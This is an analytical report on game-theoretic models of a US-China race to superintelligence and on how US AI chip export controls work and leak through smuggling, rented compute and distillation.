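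The other assumption is that countries that pause still get superintelligence later. If a pause instead meant that nobody ever built it, and this was worth 0, a country would gain by racing alone until C reached 5.67. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats a pause this way and still concludes that agreement is possible. By its formula, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning far more than this, for instance because superintelligence could save them from ageing.

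*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, reaches a similar dividing line. In its model, the country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, so the faster country gains 0.5 − x in probability, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, the shared cost of hurried development, and a trust game if c is larger. With x at 0.2 and A − B at 10, the dividing line is a cost of 3.

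Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them gets AGI. In many repeated games, the threat of future punishment keeps players cooperating. Here the game ends when AGI arrives, so the threat is weaker the sooner players expect AGI. Restraint is easiest to sustain when AGI is probably still some way off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. This weakens the hope that governments will agree once the danger is obviously near.

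### When one side is ahead

The United States and China are not equally strong, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by modeling one state as the frontrunner and the other as the laggard. Four quantities determine what the two states do. The capability gap is the size of the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win, and it can exceed that value. The last quantity is uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. The greater this uncertainty, the less a lead guarantees victory.

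Racing carries a 15% risk, as in the worked example. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But in their model, only the winner's carelessness causes a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still finish first, because racing makes a rival faster but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

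These quantities place the two states in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would do so much harm that both pause. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than it fears a catastrophe. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and the states have to convince each other that they will hold back. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

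The formulas in the paper's appendix show where the boundaries lie. When two states are equal, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), the states are in Preemption until the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. They are in Trust from there up to about 8.9 times, and in Safe Harmony beyond that. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, Trust begins at 0.8 times. So a government can make restraint easier by making defeat less frightening, even if no one's view of the danger changes.

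Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived danger is rising. They cite the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on the largest models, opinion polls, the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This evidence of concern comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and mostly from Western experts, voters and officials. It is weak evidence of how Beijing would weigh a catastrophe against an American victory, and a mutual pause requires both governments to fear a catastrophe more than the other's victory.

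### Racing, pacing and safety research

In these games, states choose once between full speed and a halt. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model in which players can change speed at any moment and safety research can also advance. The players are two firms, and Fudenberg and Koh only suggest that the results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

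Each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and the risk generally grows the further past it the firm gets. The firms can therefore keep developing without danger if they advance at speed g, alongside safety research. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

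A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, it grows at g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, but it also risks disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarize that risk as the effective hazard, the constant risk per unit of time that would make racing worth as much as it is under the changing risk the firms face.

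Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed (g = 0.5) and α − β = 0.1. Racing then adds 0.05 to growth. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing once the effective hazard reaches 0.05 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, that is roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year.

The same figure, (1 − g)(α − β), is the lower of two cutoffs in the paper. When the hazard is below it, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. So once the hazard is high enough that both firms would gain from pacing, they can also sustain it. But they may still race, because racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15. Between them, both firms would be better off pacing, but both will race if each expects the other to.

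The width of this trap is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the harm that a rival's progress does. That harm could be much larger for states than lost sales are for firms, which would make the trap wider. But the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A government that also cares about its citizens' lives should find pacing easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh point out for firms that care about harm to society.

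Faster safety research favours restraint in this model. When g is 0.8 and the other numbers are unchanged, the two cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06. Better safety methods encourage racing by making it less dangerous, but they also let a careful firm move almost as fast as a reckless one, and in the model the second effect is stronger.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then race unseen and build a lead that its rival cannot erase. When the risk is low, pacing fails however short the delay is, and when the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. At risk levels in between, pacing can survive delays only up to a certain length.

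That limit can be quite sensitive to the risk. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 0.15, the paper's formula allows a delay of about 3.1 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.08, but only about 1 at 0.06. Firms can therefore gain by showing each other their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, which already studies AI companies' internal models.

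*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, shows that being able to see a rival's behaviour doesn't always help. It begins with two remarks from the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In this paper's model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop.

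If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, and if it is high, two sensible firms will almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can do harm because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. If both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. This suggests that a little more openness between Washington and Beijing might achieve nothing or make things worse, while a lot more would help. The record of past cooperation between rivals bears on whether governments can check each other's work that closely.

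### The argument over racing

People who want the United States to race usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) summarizes the case for racing before arguing against it. The case is that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, that an authoritarian state with that power would threaten American security, and that some other country is racing or will race. Other arguments for racing are that AGI could cure diseases sooner if it arrived sooner, and that a slowdown would also hold back safety researchers, who need advanced models to study.

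Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, a rival has reason to attack before anyone finishes building it. (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.) A system that strong would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have power over their fellow citizens that no constitution could check. On this view, the race is a trust game, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to, because racing is so bad for both.

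Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think even imperfect verification would be enough. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that were 2.5 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to two in three. Someone who believes the United States could control superintelligence, and use it well, has no reason to accept a payoff for mutual restraint five times as high as the payoff for racing alone.

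Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the premise that leading in AI gives a country a decisive advantage. They argue that AI may improve in many small steps, none of which gives a decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead, which would be hard to achieve when rivals can steal a model, distil it or sabotage the project. Defenders of the premise reply that an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Arbel and Tokson doubted, could create such a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then nobody would have the advantage. That is a good reason to fear an intelligence explosion, but a lucky or skilful leader could still stay in control.

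They make their case with a series of payoff tables. In the first, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and for racing alone to 3 because victory may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. In the final table, racing does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races, so a government that took its rival's behaviour as fixed would still lose nothing by racing.

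Their argument rests on the claim, which Arbel and Tokson also make, that a race can be self-fulfilling. Advocates of racing doubt that China would hold back if its rivals did. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a route to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

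Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. They noted that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries and that many leading models were open-weight. The last two points still largely hold, but China's reported state programme for AI infrastructure weakens the first. But data centres can serve many purposes, so spending on them doesn't show that Beijing is aiming at superintelligence.

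Racing can also be rational for a government that takes the danger seriously. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they will build it. To change their minds, someone would have to show that American restraint would make China less likely to build it.

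If AI development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Faster progress also gives them better models to study and to use as assistants, so the net effect on their research is uncertain. It is more likely to undermine safeguards that depend on laws, institutions and treaties, because more capable models do little to speed those up.

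Some analysts reject the choice between racing and slowing down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for AGI whatever course it takes, by making its AI systems more resilient and learning to counter an enemy's. In the models' terms, such preparation would reduce the winner's advantage and, if it worked, also make restraint easier.

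### What this implies for export controls

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country that races has two priorities, to avoid slowing its own development and to slow its rival's. American chip controls fit the second. But controls that widen the gap between the United States and its rival could also give Washington time to be careful. Roussel and colleagues include this gap as a variable in their model, which makes it possible to compare the two effects.

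The table below applies their formulas to three leads, again assuming that the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty. On the model's scale, a state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15, so a reckless laggard can overcome a lead of 0.1 but usually not a lead of 0.2.

| Frontrunner's lead | Both can pause if the cost of losing control is above | Both will not race if that cost is above |
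|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 3.56 | 1.35 |

A wider gap makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose both governments think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. If neither leads, they are in a trust game, where the chance of catastrophe is zero if they trust each other and 15% if they don't. With a lead of 0.1, both race, and the chance is 15%. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races alone. The laggard then wins about 38% of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6%.

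The middle case is the worst of the three because the lead is large enough to make the laggard desperate but too small to let the frontrunner relax. Controls that hold China back a little could be more dangerous than either no controls or very effective ones. The ranking changes if the governments are more frightened. At a cost of 3, both can still pause with a lead of 0.1 but not with a lead of 0.2. Nobody has measured the American lead on this scale, so Washington can't know which row it is in. But the model counts against both the common assumption that a larger lead is always safer and the idea that parity always is.

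A lead also helps only if the frontrunner uses it to be more cautious. In the model, the frontrunner always does so once pausing is to its advantage. But Ferguson's account of the competition among American companies suggests that the leading firms are also racing each other, and a Chinese delay wouldn't remove that pressure.

Controls can change the winner's advantage as well as the gap. If Beijing reads them as an attempt to keep China permanently weak, it will expect worse treatment after an American victory and therefore see a larger winner's advantage. Suppose the two sides start equal with a winner's advantage of 0.7, and controls produce a lead of 0.1 and raise the winner's advantage to 1. The cost at which both can pause then rises from 0.81 to 2.79. An offer to share the benefits of AI would reduce the winner's advantage, but only if Beijing believed it.

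The effect of having less compute is also uncertain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of an AGI disaster, depending on the size of the market. If the same is true of countries, a shortage of chips would delay Chinese AGI without necessarily making it safer, since a lab short of compute may cut safety work first.

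Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model points to another problem with a policy of staying ahead. When one firm leads, the two reach joint restraint by letting the follower catch up. The leader slows down, the follower races until they are level, and both then advance with safety research. If the follower slowed down earlier, the leader would only have to wait longer. If the same holds for states, Washington can't use the controls to preserve its lead indefinitely and also expect China to hold back with it. At some point it would have to accept a smaller lead in exchange for restraint.

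Separation may also make each side slower to notice what the other is doing. When Chinese labs rent American chips abroad, the data centre owners know who their customers are and how much compute they use. Once those labs move to Huawei's chips at home, outsiders have to rely on satellite images of sites like the one in Inner Mongolia, which can show how large a data centre is but not what the labs are training there.

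## How the chip controls work and where they leak

The controls' effect on restraint depends on how much computing power they keep from China. Each rule works through a chain of chipmakers, dealers, data centres and foreign governments. Chinese companies have found ways around the rules at several points in that chain, and some leaks don't involve chips.

### What needs a licence, and who enforces it

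The main rule for AI chips uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, sellers have generally needed an American licence to send a data-centre chip to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A weaker chip can also need a licence if it has enough performance for its area. Sellers also need licences for servers containing such chips, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and many of the machines used to make them.

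Factories outside the United States make most of these goods. Washington claims authority over the goods through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign products made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory has some American equipment, so the rule applies to an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a dealer ships to Malaysia. It also applies to chips that Chinese companies design and want TSMC to make. A factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule of November 2026 left fewer ways to overcome that presumption for some designers' chips.

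BIS issues the licences and investigates suspicious sales, and the Justice Department prosecutes. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. But these agencies depend on other governments for police work abroad, and those governments enforce their own laws. Singapore does not enforce export controls that another state imposes alone, though it will act against fraud, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Much of the daily checking therefore falls to Nvidia, the server makers and their customers, who all profit from the sales.

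### How a shortage of chips becomes a later model

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that the chip controls ultimately target AI. A lab needs chips to test ideas, train models, and answer users' questions. With half as many chips, it must spend roughly twice as long training the same model, train a smaller one, or take chips away from its users. CSIS puts the number of processors used for GPT-4 in 2023 at about 25,000 and cites estimates that training could require millions by 2030. If needs grow that fast, a country can acquire more chips every year and still face a growing shortage.

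Chinese chips only partly relieve the shortage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Developers who can't get them can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. So a shortage will probably delay a model or make it more expensive, and will only rarely prevent it.

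A chip shortage may also do damage that model rankings don't measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year while the United States kept far more chips. One good model needs only a fraction of a country's computing power. The rest determines how many labs can train such models and how many people and companies can use them. By September 2026, Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

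### Why equipment controls take longer to work

A ban on chip sales can hurt China within months because it stops the next delivery, but it can also fail within months if smugglers find another route or Washington grants a licence. Controls on chipmaking equipment work much more slowly. Chinese factories keep the machines they already have, so they fall further behind only as factories elsewhere move on to finer circuits. These controls are also harder to evade. A server fits in a crate, but one of ASML's most advanced machines is about the size of a bus and needs the company's engineers to keep it running.

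The effects of the chip controls build up slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Huawei's older manufacturing processes will matter more by then, because Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will have grown from nearly three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei hopes to make up for its older processes by stacking circuits vertically, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the first AI chip of that kind before 2030.

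A single generous decision to license chip sales could cancel what the equipment controls had achieved over several years. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Diversion through third countries

The simplest leak is a legal sale to a company in a third country, followed by an illegal shipment to China. The best-documented suspect is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. American officials opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the officials asked it for sales records, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Published figures for Megaspeed's Nvidia purchases range from $4.8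 billion over two years (Evertiq, 2026) to $12 billion in deals (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Neither figure shows how many of the chips went on to China.

On December 8, 2026, federal prosecutors added Megaspeed's alleged dealings to a case they had begun in March over about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They charged a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed, used his own companies to hide the real buyers, and helped arrange shipment to China. One alleged recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to Scribner (2026), *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*. Prosecutors also allege that a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, had a broker buy more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed through a Japanese front company. The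 co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and another defendant signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Megaspeed has said that it takes its obligations seriously and that it hired a law firm to count its chips.

Singapore's own investigation shows how hard it is to track servers across borders. In February 2025, police began looking into suspected false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. A year later they found too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that they had received only limited information, although Singapore had asked for help with its questions about Super Micro in 2025. *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed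 after US blacklisting* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the investigation of the company itself was still open when Washington blacklisted it on November 23, 2026. By then, 17 months had passed since Nvidia's last permitted sale. Newer chips overtake older ones every year or two, so that is a long delay, and any diverted chips could have trained several models in the meantime.

Smuggling seems to add substantially to China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). That would be about a third of the country's total. Yet by the US government's count, 17 people have been charged in six investigations since Trump returned to office.

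### Rented computing

Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models this way in Southeast Asia. ChinaTechNews cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips supply a quarter of China's AI computing power. If that estimate and Epoch AI's are both right, smuggling and renting together supply nearly three-fifths of the total. The share falls to half if Epoch AI's smuggled third refers only to computing power inside China.

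The licensing rule of November 19 applies when a seller knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model, and roughly 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several linked sites, and a data centre that takes on Chinese customers later also needs a licence. The rule also covers foreign goods with a small American component, which are normally exempt from US export rules.

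The rule still has gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Inspectors may struggle to police that exemption, since the same chips can also train a language model. The rule also depends on what the seller knows about the data centre's customers, and it controls the chips but not their rental. A bill that would let BIS license the rental passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs to make providers identify their customers, because otherwise it cannot find out how Chinese companies use the chips they rent.

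Chinese labs appear to take the rule seriously. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies have some reason to exaggerate such harm in public, but this forecast came from people speaking anonymously and is more specific than lobbying complaints usually are.

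### Leaks that no customs officer can stop

The chip rules don't cover distillation, because the developer buys only a stronger model's answers. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

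Sources disagree on how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed US official said that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up so far. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A lab can't distil a model that nobody has released, so a lab that relied entirely on distillation would always be at least one release behind, much like the Soviet engineers who copied IBM.

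American export rules exempt published research, and methods developed in the United States usually work in China too. Open-weight releases go further because anyone can download the finished model, and neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for exporting certain model weights, but the November rule removed that control along with most of the rest.

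*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long a rival needs to find a substitute for an AI model that its developer keeps back, when the rival can try theft, distillation, foreign releases and other routes. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of success per year, these rates add up. If three routes would each take two years on average alone, the average with all three open is eight months. Closing one raises it to a year, and closing a second raises it to two years. If leaks in the chip controls work the same way, closing one achieves little until most of the others are closed too.

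But this arithmetic only works for routes that can replace each other, as smuggled and rented chips can. A lab needs both know-how and hardware, so if American knowledge leaks quickly and chips leak slowly, the supply of chips determines when the lab has a working model. This is the best reason to think that chip controls could still matter when papers, model answers and weights cross the border freely. Distillation and better methods weaken this argument, though, because they also reduce the number of chips a lab needs.

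### How large the gap is

The estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, rests on a chain of inferences. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment on satellite images and worked out how much power the buildings could use. They then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gave the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, that range is 3% to 12% of its capacity. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, but Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 at least until then.

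One site can't represent a country, but the national totals are less certain. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and estimated China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States at the end of 2026. BCG had put China at 31, and Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Comparisons in H100s also use each chip's peak speed, so they overstate the performance of chips whose software keeps them from reaching it.

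The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Estimates by Wang and Asia Society range from two to nine months. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at nine months in late November, up from an earlier three to six months. The estimates don't share a common test, so the apparent increase may partly reflect differences in measurement. Still, a lag of less than a year is surprisingly short for a country with perhaps a seventh or an eighth of its rival's computing power. Chinese labs can follow a path that American labs have already found, which takes fewer resources than finding it.

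### The H200 and other reversals

Frequent changes in US policy have also created leaks in the controls. The Trump administration allowed H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue, and ChinaTechNews reports that officials later approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as tied to the Chinese military. Officials also approved H200 sales to a company whose registered address was empty.

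An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed. If nearly all of the approved chips were H200s, the licences covered more computing power than smugglers are thought to have brought into China through 2025. Most of the approved chips never arrived because Beijing held them back, so Beijing did more than Washington to limit this legal inflow.

The rules for third countries went through a similar cycle. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, objecting that it burdened industry and offended countries in its "second tier", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Eighteen months later, BIS imposed licence requirements on five countries from that tier: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there if the exporters file monthly reports. BIS said that the Treasury and the National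 Security Council had written the new rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen happen before. Trump's cabinet was divided over how to respond to the diversion of chips, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China amid tensions*.

Such reversals weaken controls even when the final rule is strict. Buyers can stock up while the rules are loose, and dealers have less reason to invest in checking customers under a rule that may not last. The reversals also make the controls harder to judge, because no version has stayed in force long enough for a fair test.

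### Are the controls working slowly or failing?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in computing power, which Somala and Bye expect to remain in 2030. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations in January 2026 because of the shortage. Supporters can also cite the leaks as evidence in their favour, since companies with enough chips at home would be unlikely to take legal risks or rent computing power abroad. On this view, Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones by using American computing power and models, and will fall behind as Washington closes those routes.

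Critics point to Asia Society's estimate that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank while the controls grew stricter. They expect each new rule to lead to a new workaround, as the ban on chip sales led to the rental business, and they doubt that any administration will keep the controls strict for long. The controls also encourage China to build its own chips, which could leave Washington with less influence than before.

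Both accounts fit the facts so far. Deciding between them would require knowing how far behind Chinese labs would be without U.S. controls, which nobody can observe. The evidence seems to reflect leaks in the controls as much as the controls themselves.

The new rule will offer a better test of whether limited computing power holds Chinese labs back once its grace period for existing data centres ends in mid-February 2027. If computing power is the constraint, labs that rent most of it abroad should slow down over the following year compared with those that have plenty of chips at home, and Moonshot's releases should come further apart. If the renters release models as often as before, either they needed the chips less than supporters believe or they found others. Comparing Chinese labs with each other is more informative than comparing them with American ones, which could pull ahead for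 reasons unrelated to the rule.

Black-market prices would help separate those two explanations. A rising premium on smuggled Nvidia chips would mean buyers still want them and can't easily get them, while a falling one would point to new supply or weaker demand. Tests that no developer has seen would also help, because a distilled model may do better on familiar questions than on new ones.

The equipment controls will take longer to judge. If Nvidia still has about eleven times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, as Epoch AI forecasts, the controls will have held roughly as expected. A much smaller ratio would mean that Chinese suppliers had learned to manage without the restricted equipment sooner than Epoch AI expected.

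## Why economic pressure leads rivals to build substitutes

How long the controls keep working depends partly on how hard China tries to replace what it can no longer buy, and the controls themselves affect that effort. A country has a reason to make its own version of any input a rival could withhold, even if that version is worse and costs more. Political scientists and economists have worked out when this reason is strong enough to split a market, and China's chip industry is a large test of their theories.

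### How a trade network becomes a weapon

In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the nuclear agreement with Iran and restore sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign companies even if they had no presence in America. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why such penalties work. Large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points that handle most of the traffic, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against everyone else. Many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power instead, because countries that trade come to depend on each other.

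Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit the hub of a network. It can collect information as it passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off from the network (the "chokepoint effect"). Either way, the state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies at the hub. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, Washington could collect information without its allies' help but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

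The chip industry fits this description well. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia are hubs, the foreign direct product rule gives Washington a legal claim over what they sell, and BIS can enforce it. As with SWIFT, Washington needs allies, because ASML answers to the Dutch government. The hubs also supply information, such as sales records. If China stops using American chips, Washington will lose both that information and its ability to cut China off.

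### From threat to fragmentation

Farrell and Newman pointed out that states might overuse these tools and that their targets would respond. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model that response in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a dominant country, the hegemon, sells an input that companies everywhere use, and each of the other countries can make a partial substitute at home.

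Each government first sets taxes and subsidies that steer its own companies towards the foreign input or the home version, and it cannot change them later. The hegemon then offers each foreign company continued access to the input if the company does what the hegemon wants, such as paying money or using less of the home version. A company that refuses loses the input.

A company will comply with a hegemon's demands only if complying costs it no more than losing the input would. An unconstrained hegemon will demand as much as the company would accept, leaving it no better off than if it had refused. The company's government can therefore help it only by reducing the losses from refusal, which means improving the domestic substitute before any threat arrives.

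A domestic substitute improves as more domestic companies use it. The government therefore subsidises it and discourages use of the foreign input, even though the foreign input is better. Companies won't switch on their own, because each is too small to notice that its purchases help or hurt the substitute. Beijing may have held back H200 chips that Chinese internet companies were keen to buy because it had reason to consider how the purchases would affect Huawei.

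This defence also harms other countries, because the foreign input is more useful when more countries use it. Each country that leaves makes the input less useful to those that stay, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the simplest version of their model, every country bans the hegemon's input and relies on its own, and all of them would have been better off if nobody had used coercion or defended against it. That outcome is extreme because the hegemon in the simple version takes everything it can. In their general model, countries move away from the hegemon's inputs but need not break with it completely.

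### Why a supplier can gain by tying its own hands

An example with made-up numbers shows how coercion can be self-defeating. Suppose a country's companies earn 100 using a foreign input and would earn 60 using a well-developed home version. But if they use the foreign input, the home version deteriorates, and they would earn only 40 if they suddenly had to switch to it.

The hegemon can then demand 60, the difference between 100 and 40, which leaves the companies with 40. A government that foresees this will keep its companies on the home version, where they earn 60, and the hegemon will get nothing. If the hegemon could commit to never taking more than 20, the companies would keep 80 and the hegemon would get 20, so both would be better off.

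Clayton and colleagues prove that the hegemon is better off if it promises to take only a small enough share than if it makes no promise. They suggest that this is one reason great powers set up bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, whose rules also constrain their founders. But their model assumes that the hegemon keeps its promise.

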